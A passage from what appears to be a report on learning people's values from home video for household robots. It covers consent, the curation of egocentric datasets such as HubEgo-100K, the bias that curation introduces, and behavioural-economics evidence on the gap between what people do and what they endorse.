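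Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, told Kava that vendors facing rising prices and constant fear of eviction will accept such an offer, and that their acceptance does not make it legitimate. Instawork said that contributors see the rate before they accept and can ask it to delete their data. None of the vendors Kava spoke to knew they could request deletion.

The vendors did their normal work, but Instawork also advertises for people to perform kitchen tasks in Airbnbs for 25,000 rupees a month. These workers follow a list, say each command aloud and repeat one task for a whole shift, so their behaviour shows what is on the list. People who film in their own homes fall somewhere between these two groups. A man who normally leaves his shirts creased may iron them all, or even iron them twice, if ironing earns him money.

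Pay, like an audience, makes the filmed activity more valuable to the person, and recordings of paid hours alone can't separate this effect from the person's own preference. But the company controls the pay and not the audience. If it varied the hourly rate at random, it could measure how much more ironing people did at higher rates and estimate how much they would do unpaid. That estimate would still be a guess, because few people film their ironing without being paid.

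### The other people in the home

When one person wears a camera at home, everyone else in the house may be filmed. California requires all parties to a private conversation to consent to its recording, so the students in Manson and Robbins's study wore a large button reading "This conversation may be recorded". The university's lawyers reasoned that anyone who read the button and kept talking had agreed. Only six of the 72 students mentioned bad reactions, such as stares or uncomfortable friends. But Manson and Robbins could not question the people the students had talked to, and they acknowledge that strangers may have avoided anyone wearing the button. Family members can't easily avoid someone who wears a camera at home.

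A company could require everyone in the household to agree. If each person had a 50% chance of agreeing and decided independently, half of people living alone would take part, but only a quarter of couples and about 6% of families of four. Family members often think alike, so the real drop would be smaller, but the footage would still show too few large households.

If only the wearer has to agree, more families take part, but the company then has to deal with everyone else who appears. Amirian and colleagues got consent from each HubEgo-100K contributor and removed everyone else's face from the footage.

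### Whose homes are in the datasets

Three well-documented egocentric datasets differ a lot in how many people they cover and how much they show of each person. The figures come from Amirian and colleagues, with simple averages. The method of counting places differs between datasets.

| | EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Ego4D | HubEgo-100K, first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 931 | 12,227 |
| Places | 45 kitchens in 4 cities | 74 locations in 9 countries | 15,548 workplaces and homes |
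| Average time per person | 2.7 hours | 3.9 hours | 50 minutes |
| Home footage | All, but only kitchens | Part of a mix of daily activities | 17% of hours |

HubEgo-100K is by far the most varied of the three, and household footage makes up 17% of its hours, which is still about 1,760 hours. Most of this shows maintenance, such as assembling furniture, changing light bulbs, deep-cleaning sofas and repotting plants. None of the 56 kinds of task is cooking a meal at home. The "daily chores" category contains about 11 hours of making beds, sweeping floors, taking out the rubbish and feeding pets (48 minutes). Nearly half of all the footage comes from afternoons and only 17% from evenings, when many families are together.

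An AI model sorted the footage into 18 groups of skills. The group "human interaction and handoffs" contains 0.1 of the 10,124 hours, or about six minutes.

The release does not include contributors' age, sex, income or country. This protects them, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from checking what kinds of people live in these homes.

### From a recording to a dataset

Amirian and colleagues describe nine stages between filming and the finished dataset. Suppose a mother films herself assembling a bunk bed for her two sons, and her recording enters this process. Her task is suitable because assembling flat-pack furniture is one of the 56 tasks.

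An app records the video along with data from the phone's motion sensors, and software then checks that she wore the phone on her head. A vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, divides the recording into segments and keeps only those in which her hands perform the named task. It drops the ten minutes she spends on the floor with a cup of tea. Two more models check one frame per second for hands, and the system cuts every long stretch without any. It also cuts the time she spends standing back to judge whether the top bunk is too close to the window.

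The privacy stage checks a frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces, and private text such as documents and screens. When the younger boy asks to turn the Allen key, she lets him, although it takes three times as long. The system cuts every frame flagged as showing him, with a margin of five seconds. Her husband then comes in to say the ladder is on the wrong side, and they argue. If his face appears in two or more checked frames in a row, the system cuts that stretch, but if it appears in only one, the system withholds the whole segment.

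The remaining pieces become episodes of up to 30 minutes, and software checks their timing. The company then balances the hours across task types so that none dominates, so it might leave her out if it already has plenty of furniture footage. A model then writes a short description of what her hands are doing. The released version has no sound, so an argument behind her while she tightened bolts would be lost. If she had filmed herself bathing the boys instead, none of the footage would have been kept, because Amirian and colleagues also remove care tasks performed on another person.

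The remaining footage is a good record of how to put a bed together. But it doesn't show who the bed is for, or that she let a small boy slow her down, which was probably the best evidence in the full recording of what she cares about.

The footage also doesn't show her deciding to build the bed. Inverse reinforcement learning compares what people did with what they could have done instead, such as spending the afternoon at the park, but this footage begins once the contributor has a task to record. *EgoLive* (2026), a dataset from JD.com, leaves out even more of these choices. Recruited operators recorded clips of a single continuous activity, typically lasting one to three minutes. Such clips may show how someone prefers to fold a shirt, but not whether they thought folding it was worth the time.

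Figure describes five stages for selecting and preparing its videos. Automatic filters check each video's technical and visual quality and whether its content is suitable. Human analysts then check samples of individual users' videos for deliberate attempts to fool the filters. To remove duplicates, software converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos, and discards any segment whose embedding is too close to that of a segment Figure has already accepted. Figure then rebalances the remaining footage, using quotas for each task and clusters of similar embeddings, and adds captions.

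Figure also gives contributors feedback while they use the app. They can learn which videos the company accepts, so the filters probably influence what people film as well as what the company keeps. A contributor whose videos keep failing because her daughter wanders into view may start filming during school hours.

### How curation changes frequencies

Deduplication and quotas can distort the preferences a program infers, even when they don't completely remove any kind of activity. Under the Boltzmann model, the program infers the strength of a preference from how often a person chooses each option, and both methods can change those frequencies in the footage.

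Suppose a man makes porridge on 90 mornings out of 100 and eggs on the other 10. Then bD, the product of his reliability and the strength of his preference for porridge, is ln(90/10) = 2.20. Recordings of the same breakfast look much alike, so deduplication keeps only five porridge mornings and five egg mornings. From these, the program estimates that bD is ln(5/5) = 0, meaning that he has no preference.

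In general, curation adds

ln(k₁/k₂)

to the estimate, where k₁ and k₂ are the shares of each kind of footage that survive. Here k₁ is 5/90 and k₂ is 5/10, so the shift is −2.20 and exactly cancels his preference. Deduplication does the most damage to habits, because the more often someone does the same thing in the same way, the more of it the software throws away.

The effect of quotas is clear in HubEgo-100K, where thirteen task types have 69 or 70 hours of footage each. A program that treated these figures as a record of how people spend their time would infer that they spend as long changing bulbs and batteries as they do on their lawns and hedges, and about 17 times as long as they spend making beds. Amirian and colleagues warn that each task's share of the footage does not reflect how often people do it.

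A company could undo this damage if it kept count of what it discarded. Someone who knew k₁ and k₂ in the porridge example could add the 2.20 back. But the HubEgo-100K release includes neither the discarded footage nor the software that selected it. A count also wouldn't help with moments that the rules always remove. If the rules remove every scene with a child, the surviving share is zero, and a program can't work out from the remaining footage how often a mother stopped work to help her son.

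### Why companies cut so much

The privacy rules are well justified. Small children can't meaningfully agree to appear in a dataset, and a husband who walks into the room hasn't agreed either. Anyone who fills in a short form can download HubEgo-100K and use it for any purpose, including commercial ones, so it shouldn't contain people's marital arguments.

The other rules make sense for teaching robots to move. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment with Ego4D in which adding the raw video made a robot perform worse than training on robot data alone. Adding only the quarter of the footage with a steady camera and visible hands made it perform better than robot data alone. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but they support cutting footage like the tea break.

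Robots also benefit more from many homes than from many hours in each. In another study that Amirian and colleagues describe, performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per setting, while 32 settings were enough for about 90% success with new objects in new places. A company applying this finding would record thousands of people briefly, but learning what is typical of one family requires many hours of recording in the same home.

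These datasets were not made to record how people live, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to do so. The criticism applies to anyone who later treats them as such a record.

A project designed to study values could instead protect privacy by letting participants listen to their own recordings and delete whatever they like before any researcher hears them. The students in Manson and Robbins's study did this. On average they deleted 1.1% of the clips, and at least half deleted nothing. They may have deleted the worst quarrels, and their friends had no chance to delete anything, but this approach loses far less of ordinary life than removing every face and all the sound. It depends on researchers keeping the recordings to themselves, which would be difficult for a company that wants to sell or publish them.

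### Weighting and its limits

Survey researchers usually deal with an unbalanced sample by weighting it. They count some people more heavily than others until the sample matches the population on known characteristics, such as age.

Suppose a company wants to know how many families usually eat dinner together, but its volunteers are younger on average than the population.

| | Share of population | Share of volunteers | Weight | Volunteers who eat together |
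|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents under 35 | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Parents 35 or over | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 70% |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the volunteers. Weighting raises the company's estimate of how many families eat together from 52% to 61% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 70%).

This is correct if, within each age group, the volunteers eat together as often as the families who refused. But perhaps families who eat together are half as likely as other families to agree to be filmed, because dinner is the time they most want to themselves. In each age group, the odds that a family eats together would then be twice the odds among the volunteers, and the true figure for all families would be about 75%. Or perhaps these families are proud of their dinners and twice as likely to agree, in which case the true figure would be about 45%. In all three cases,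 the company would have the same footage and calculate 61%. Wenz and Keusch, who studied Americans' willingness to install a research app, note that bias may arise when willing and unwilling people differ in what the study measures.

The Dutch study shows how easily this could go unnoticed. Struminskaya and colleagues used government registers to compare the people who filmed their surroundings with everyone who answered the survey. Across 13 characteristics, including age, income and home ownership, the average difference was only two percentage points. The largest difference was among city dwellers, who were over-represented by about six points. Weighting on these characteristics would probably have changed most results very little, even though about five people in six refused to film.

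This is reassuring for a study of, say, car ownership. But the registers don't record whether a family gets along or tidies up before visitors arrive, and Struminskaya and colleagues point out that the registers probably lack the most relevant characteristics. The gap in conscientiousness that Manson and Robbins found was between students of similar age at the same university, so weighting by age and education would not have removed it.

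Weighting fails most obviously for attitudes to privacy. Everyone in a paid collection accepted a camera at home for a few dollars an hour, so a program trained on their footage could infer that people don't much mind who sees inside their homes. Weighting participants by age or income wouldn't correct this, because the people who would have refused at any price aren't in the data. A household robot with a camera should take those people into account.

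The only real remedy is to learn about the people who refuse. Keusch's study drew on members of an existing panel, so the researchers already had everyone's answers to earlier surveys and could compare those who installed the app with those who didn't. When people turned down a request, Struminskaya and colleagues asked them a question. Those who wouldn't film their surroundings, for example, had to say whether anyone else was present. A company could likewise ask families who refuse a camera how often they eat dinner together. Some would refuse to answer that too, and the company would have to rely on what the rest say they do.

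## Studies of what people do against what they say they want

In the worked example, which uses invented figures, parents read to their children on 42 evenings out of 100 when nobody was filming, but on reflection would have wanted to read on 90. Economists and psychologists have measured real gaps between what people do and what they say they want, mostly outside the home. In some of their studies behaviour was a poor guide to what people wanted, and in others the problem was what people said.

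### Desires and lapses

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) examined how often people want things that clash with their other goals. The researchers gave 205 people in and around the German city of Würzburg a handheld device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They said how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They answered 92% of the beeps and reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat.

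Nearly half of the desires (47%) conflicted at least mildly with one of the person's goals, as when someone on a diet wants pie. People tried to resist 42% of all their desires. They acted on 17% of the ones they tried to resist and 70% of the others.

A camera would mostly record the desires people acted on. Out of 1,000 desires, people would try to resist 420 and give in to about 73 of those. They would act on about 404 of the other 580. So about 15% of the acts on film would be things the person had been trying not to do, which makes behaviour a better guide to what people want than the 47% figure might suggest. But the footage wouldn't show which acts those were, and it would leave out the 347 desires that people successfully resisted. On film, a woman who resists a second glass of wine looks just like a woman who doesn't want one, though the first has done more to show what she endorses.

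Some kinds of act are safer evidence of what people value than others. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) broke the same desires down by type. On a scale from 0 to 4, conflict averaged 0.37 for non-alcoholic drinks, 0.84 for eating and 1.69 for sleep. When participants were alone, they gave in to 26% of the desires they were resisting, compared with 18% when other people were present. But they were less likely to resist if they could see others already doing what they wanted to do.

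People who scored high on self-control reported fewer conflicts and tried to resist less often. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that such people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. If so, someone who wants to eat less sugar may never buy biscuits. A camera in her living room would then record no sign of that goal, and her shopping would be better evidence of it. Eating a treat is also not always a failure of self-control. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) cites a study in which people with more self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after a task that required self-control.

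The Würzburg participants were 25 years old on average, and almost three-quarters were students. Parents of small children may well feel more conflict about sleep. The study also relied on people to say which of their desires conflicted with a goal, and they wouldn't always endorse the goal. Someone may resist pie because of a diet that she later thinks was silly.

### Paying for a gym and not going

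In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England, and found members whose behaviour gave conflicting evidence of what they wanted. At two of the clubs, the usual monthly fee was $70 to $85, but people could instead pay $12 a visit or buy ten visits for $100.

The 866 members who took a monthly contract without a subsidy paid an average of $75.26 a month over their first six months and came 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying for each visit. Those who joined early in the study paid an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than if they had paid for each visit.

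A $75 monthly membership is cheaper than the ten-visit pass only for someone who comes at least seven or eight times a month. A program given only the contract would infer that these people wanted to exercise about twice a week, while one given only their visits would infer that once a week was enough for them. Both are revealed preferences, and the records alone don't show which one the members would endorse.

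DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation. They asked 48 people in a shopping mall about their exercise, and those who used a health club expected to go an average of 9.5 times in the following month. The members in the records went 4.17 times. The comparison is rough because these were different people. Some members might also have chosen the flat fee to get themselves to go more often, since it makes each extra visit free, but that doesn't explain why members let more than two full months pass, on average, between their last visit and the end of their contract. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

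Many people own an exercise bike that they use only to hang shirts on. A robot that inferred what they want from the purchase would clear the shirts off, while one that inferred it from how they used the bike over the past year would suggest selling it.

### Time on social media

The father who scrolls on the sofa says he would rather be reading to his daughter. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much of people's time on social media comes from lapses like his. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

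The app let some randomly chosen participants set daily limits for themselves. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases they couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

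In a second random draw, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut 56 minutes a day, so almost an hour of their daily scrolling was worth less than $2.50 to them. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so some of the earlier scrolling had evidently been habit.

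Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model in which giving in today makes a person want more tomorrow. They estimated that people with perfect self-control would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a cut of 31%. Habit accounts for the difference between this estimate and the 22-minute cut from the limit feature, and the size of that difference depends on the model's assumptions, such as linear demand. The 22-minute cut was measured more directly, but the surveys walked participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have reduced use less.

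People vary a lot around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, attribute less than 10 minutes of daily phone use to poor self-control for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A robot that hid everyone's phone at eight o'clock would help some of these people and anger others.

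The overuse also did less harm than the time spent might suggest. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it cost the average user about $4.62 over three weeks, because the last few minutes of scrolling are worth nearly as much to people as what they would have done instead. That estimate leaves out losses to other people, such as the father's daughter.

Setting a limit was also behaviour, and the limits are the best evidence in the experiment of what people endorsed. They worked as evidence because participants set them a day ahead, when the phone was less tempting. People make similar choices at home without an app, such as leaving their phones in a kitchen drawer before dinner. Putting a phone away takes ten seconds, but it may be more informative than the hour of scrolling that follows if they take it out again.

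### Sensible choices that people regret having to make

Some gaps between what people do and what they say they want have causes other than weakness of will. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept.

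They then asked what the platforms would be worth if other students were leaving too. The table gives the average answers of current users.

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If only this student left | $55 | $47 |
| If the researchers were also asking the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| If every participating student left | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay for everyone on campus to stop, including themselves. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for this, as would 46% of Instagram users. The reason they most often gave for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without map apps, which the researchers included for comparison.

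Because everybody else was on TikTok, these students were better off using it than not. Their ordinary behaviour showed what they preferred in that situation, but not whether they liked the situation. No amount of phone data would have revealed the −$24 to a program, and the researchers found it only by offering students a choice they never normally get. Asking people directly gave a different answer again, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps this is because a world without TikTok is a bigger thing to wish for than a month without it on one campus.

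Students are heavy users, so the amounts could be quite different for other people. But families often face the same kind of choice. A couple may buy their 11-year-old a phone because the rest of the class has one, even though they wish none of the children had one. A camera in their home would record the child unwrapping the phone, but not necessarily the parents' wish.

### What people say they would pay

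Asking people what they want has its own problems. One is hypothetical bias, people's tendency to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real.

Researchers measure the gap between what people say and what they do by comparing answers to a hypothetical question with the choices of people who may really have to pay. In one common method, a participant names the most she would pay for a kettle, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy the kettle at that price. Otherwise, she can't buy it. She does best by naming her true maximum, because a higher figure could make her overpay and a lower one could stop her from buying at a price she would accept.

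Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they would actually pay. On average, people overstated the amount by 21%. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which take buyers the most effort to assess. Marketing textbooks tend to recommend an indirect method, in which people choose among products with different features and prices and the researcher infers what they would pay. Although this is closer to real shopping, it was about ten percentage points less accurate than asking people directly.

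Other estimates are higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 462 results from 87 studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two. Those studies used contingent valuation, a survey method economists often apply to things without a market price, such as a cleaner lake. People have little practice at pricing such things.

Warning people about the bias before they answer doesn't reliably remove it. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies that tested such warnings in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*. Three found that the warnings worked, and four had mixed results.

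If everyone overstated what they would pay for everything by 21%, a robot could still learn what a family wanted most. Uneven exaggeration is more of a problem. Suppose a family would really pay $500 for a dishwasher and $450 for a second-hand piano, but overstates the first by 10% and the second by 30%. It would say $550 for the dishwasher and $585 for the piano, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the family wanted the piano more.

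Real payments aren't a perfect measure of what people want either. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people name prices they couldn't afford for expensive goods, so what someone pays depends on how much money they have as well as what they want. A poorer family may want a dishwasher more than a richer one does and still offer less for it.

### Plans that come to nothing

People also overestimate what they will do. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these employees planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Similarly, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again.

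The employees' plans predicted almost nothing about what they did, but may still have reflected what they wanted. Studies of how companies enrol people in savings plans give some reason to think so. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Most employees evidently took whichever option required no action, so neither figure shows how many wanted to save.

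Another firm required new employees to say yes or no to its savings plan within 30 days. Enrolment fell between the opt-in and automatic rates, slightly closer to the automatic rate. If the people who never signed up at opt-in firms had not wanted to save, requiring a choice should have produced a rate close to the opt-in one. Some employees may have taken the question as a hint from their employer, but the result still suggests that many of those who said they wanted to save more meant it.

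The preference for immediate rewards that makes people take $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow can also stop them from ever starting a chore. Suppose, with numbers from Beshears and colleagues, that painting the bedroom takes 4 units of effort one day and gives 6 units of enjoyment the next, and that a woman counts everything after today at half its value. A week ahead, she values the job at 3 − 2 = 1, but on the day she values it at 3 − 4 = −1, so she puts it off every weekend.

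An observer would hear a woman say every week that she will paint her bedroom next weekend, and see that she never does. Her prediction is wrong every time, but she isn't obviously wrong to think the painting would be worth the trouble, because even on the day she is due to paint, the total enjoyment she would get from it exceeds the total effort.

An unkept promise is poor evidence of what someone will do, and weak evidence that she doesn't value what she says she does. Caregivers in Bangladesh reported washing their hands more often than observers saw them do it. They may still have valued handwashing, though some may only have been saying what they thought a fieldworker wanted to hear.

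### Behaviour in a shared home

Gym visits and savings plans mostly reflect one person's choices, but much of what a camera records at home depends on what several people want. Suppose a family eats pizza every Friday. The father would rather have curry, the mother fish and the son a burger, but pizza is the only thing nobody objects to. After fifty Fridays, a program could wrongly assign a very high probability to all of them loving pizza.

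Housework is harder to interpret. In the Los Angeles families, mothers did nearly twice as much of it as fathers. A program that treated each parent's behaviour as a free choice would infer that the mothers minded it less. That may be right, but a couple can also end up with an unequal split when both dislike the work equally.

Economists often model a couple as two people bargaining, each with some idea of what life would be like if they separated. Suppose that living together is worth 20 a week to each partner before any housework. There are ten hours of housework to do, and each hour costs whoever does it 1. If they separated, her life would be worth 4 and his would be worth 10, perhaps because he earns more. In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, they agree on the split that maximises the product of what each gains by staying. If she does h hours, she gains 16 − h and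 he gains h, so they maximise

(16 − h) × h,

which gives h = 8. She does eight hours and he does two, purely because she has more to lose.

A second couple lives next door. Separating would leave each of them with 7, so neither has the upper hand. If they disliked housework equally, they would do five hours each. But an hour of it costs this woman only about 0.68, so they maximise

(13 − 0.68h) × (3 + h),

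and she also does about eight hours. The footage from the two homes would look the same. One woman minds housework less than her husband does, and the other doesn't, but she is in a weaker position.

Custom can produce a division of housework that neither partner wants. A man who enjoys cooking may leave it to his wife because his mother always cooked and he thinks his wife would take an offer to cook as criticism. She may be tired of cooking but assume that he expects it. The couple could also be short of time or money. If he works nights, she will cook most of the dinners, and a couple who wash up by hand every evening may be unable to afford a dishwasher.

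A long recording of one home gives a program some chance of telling these explanations apart, because circumstances change. If the wife goes away for a week and the husband cooks every night with obvious pleasure, dislike of cooking can't be why he normally doesn't. If the split changes soon after she gets a better job, bargaining becomes more plausible. Clips of a few minutes from thousands of homes can't show these changes. Asking the couple is quicker, but it is probably best to ask each partner separately.

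Couples also disagree about who does what, though people's own records are better than one might expect. In a pilot study by Kelly, Thomas and colleagues (2015), people kept a diary of their day while wearing a camera and later reviewed the pictures with an interviewer. The total time spent on different activities didn't differ significantly between the diaries and the interviews, though a pilot could easily miss a moderate difference. But the diaries listed an average of 19.2 activities a day, compared with 41.1 in the interviews.

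Wearable cameras catch brief activities because they take so many pictures, roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a day in *CAPTURE24*, a British study of the same kind. At home, these activities might include finding a lost shoe or going back upstairs to turn off a light for a child. They may take little time, and some were probably hidden inside longer diary entries such as "getting the children ready". But if one parent does nearly all of them, a diary would miss much of what that parent does for the family. The pictures would show this work, but not whether the couple had ever agreed to divide it that way.

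### When choices are a good guide

Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, but they don't conclude that economists should ignore behaviour. (Normative preferences are close to endorsed ones, although people can endorse things that are bad for them.) They list five conditions under which revealed and normative preferences are likely to differ: the choice is passive, it is complex, the person has little experience of it, someone is marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

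The table applies these conditions to five things a camera might record at home. The judgements are rough, and the details of a particular family could change them.

| | Passive | Complex | Inexperienced | Marketing | Delay | As evidence of what the person endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making tea with milk | No | No | No | A little | No | Good |
| Leaving the heating on the installer's settings | Yes | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Poor |
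| Buying a video monitor for a first baby | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Poor |
| Scrolling on a phone at bedtime | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Doing the family's laundry | Partly | No | No | No | No | Mixed |

How the woman makes her tea is about as good as behavioural evidence gets, because she has made thousands of cups, she finds out at once whether she likes each one, and the Würzburg participants felt very little conflict about such drinks. A robot can safely learn that she takes milk. It should be more careful about inferring that she prefers the brand, because she may buy it for the price or because of an advert. Beshears and colleagues are unsure whether a preference created by advertising should count for less if people really do enjoy Coke more from a Coke bottle.

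The heating is more like the savings plans. A family that has never touched the settings has shown very little about how warm it likes to be, and even less if the settings are complicated. When two firms let employees join their savings plans by accepting one ready-made option, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although all the old options were still available. A family with a confusing control panel might likewise heat its home differently if the panel had only two buttons.

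Whether a couple bothers with a baby monitor for their third child is better evidence of what they want than what they bought for their first. First-time parents have never owned a monitor and may not understand what the different models do, and manufacturers have an incentive to frighten them. Beshears and colleagues cite a study of credit cards that shows how experience changes behaviour. New customers paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee made a customer about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The new customers were still learning to avoid fees, so the amount they paid was poor evidence of what they wanted.

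Scrolling gives pleasure now, while its drawbacks come later, and the companies behind the apps work hard to keep people looking. The father's scrolling shows that he finds his phone hard to put down, but not that he would choose it over the story if he had to decide at breakfast. An evening when he is tired and reads to his daughter anyway is more informative, because lack of self-control can't explain why he resisted the temptation to do something else. A program that gave equal weight to an evening of reading and an evening of scrolling would underestimate how much he values reading.

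By most of the tests Beshears and colleagues give, the woman's choice to do the laundry should reveal what she wants, because she is experienced, the task is simple, and nobody is selling her anything. However, they were thinking mainly of people who choose for themselves, and their list does not include choices made under pressure from a partner. The family may also never have discussed who does the laundry, in which case custom has worked much like the default in a savings plan. Although her behaviour is good evidence that the family wants clean clothes, it is therefore poor evidence that she wants to be the one who washes them.

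For choices that fail these tests, Beshears and colleagues recommend also looking at other evidence, including what people choose when they have to decide actively and what they report about themselves. They think governments should advise people only when most of the measures agree, and should otherwise leave them alone. A household robot could reasonably follow the same rule. If a woman does all the laundry, complains about it, and hands it over whenever someone offers, the robot can do it for her. If she does it all and says she likes it, the robot could ask her again when her husband is out, in case his presence affected her answer.

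## Which preferences count as a person's values

A family of five has roast chicken every Sunday. The mother gives the two breasts and two legs to her husband, her mother-in-law and the two children, and eats the wings herself. Cameras have recorded her doing this for fifty Sundays, and whenever anyone asks, she says she likes the wings. The family has now bought a robot that can carve, and it has to choose which piece to serve her.

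A program might go on to learn that she takes a leg when she eats leftovers alone, or that the women ate last in the house where she grew up. But if her choices, her words and her considered opinion all differ, no further fact of this kind settles which of them the robot should follow. Some economists would go by her choices, many philosophers would go by what she endorses, and some AI researchers think preferences of any kind are the wrong thing to look for.

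### Going by what people choose

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, the invisible quantity that people supposedly maximise. Most economists at the time thought nobody could measure it (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson wanted to work from purchases alone, and required only that they be consistent. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shouldn't later buy the second when they could still afford the first.

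Suppose a chicken costs $6 and a fish $3, and a family spends $15 on two chickens and one fish. One chicken and two fish would have cost $12, so the family has turned that basket down. The next week the prices are swapped, and the family spends $15 on one chicken and two fish, although two chickens and one fish would have cost only $12. No single ranking of the two baskets explains both choices.

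If a family's purchases contain no such contradiction, even across a chain of several baskets, then some utility function would produce them. Hendrik Houthakker proved a version of this in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct the function from a finite list of purchases. The programme began as an attempt to eliminate utility, but it gave economists a way to calculate it. They now use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, and a household robot would have to do something similar.

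Choices have advantages as evidence of what people value. The mother gives up a leg every Sunday, whereas she could tell a survey that she puts her family first without giving up anything. Few people would keep up a pretence that required such a sacrifice for fifty weeks unless somebody was paying them. An observer who goes by choices also doesn't have to judge people's aims. This matters more for a robot than for an economist, because if anyone decides that some of the mother's choices don't count, it will probably be a company, which may have something to sell her.

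The approach has modern defenders in philosophy, including Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2021). One advantage she sees is that economists can treat preferences as patterns of choice without committing to any theory of what goes on in people's heads. Beck replies that economists can keep this advantage and still think of preferences as mental states, as long as they define those states by what they do and not by how the brain produces them.

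Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made the best-known objections. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who stay silent on principle will look to an observer as if they care more about each other than about their own sentences. But they may care only about their own, and have found that they both do better by acting as if they didn't. Flatmates who each wash up their own dishes may be doing the same thing.

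Sen developed the point in *Rational Fools* (1977) by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern for them is sympathy. It is commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

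The mother could be acting from either motive, and the video would look the same. Suppose a leg is worth 3 to her and the wings 1. If watching her daughter enjoy the leg is worth another 4, she gets 5 by giving it away and only 3 by keeping it. If she gets no pleasure from watching but thinks a parent ought to go without, giving it away leaves her with 1 when she could have had 3.

Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen argued that the first boy would have lost nothing if sympathy would have led him to choose the small apple. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment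 instead.

This argument weakens choice as a measure of people's welfare more than as evidence of their values. A mother who gives up the chicken leg on principle eats less well, but she shows what she cares about more clearly than a mother who happens to like wings. A robot can't tell them apart by watching, though it should probably treat them differently. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces Sen's complaint that economists expect one preference ranking to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done.

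Even Samuelson's test of consistency needs outside information. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the person's aims or norms. A guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl might take one if there were two. This looks like a contradiction, because she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But her choices make sense if she considers it rude to take the last apple. Similarly, the mother may take a leg on the Sunday when her son is at a friend's house.

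The observer also has to know what people believe. Beck uses an example of Thoma's in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado, so his choice doesn't show that he likes wasabi. The mother may likewise give her son a leg because she thinks he hates wings, when he would be happy with them. Thoma accepts that economists need to describe the options as the person sees them, but argues that preferences can still be patterns in choices among options described that way. Hédoin (2016) thinks that part of Sen's critique still applies to the modern theory.

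Thoma's reply may well save the theory, but it doesn't help a program much. If the program has a video of a man eating green paste, the video doesn't show what he thought the paste was.

### Going by what people endorse

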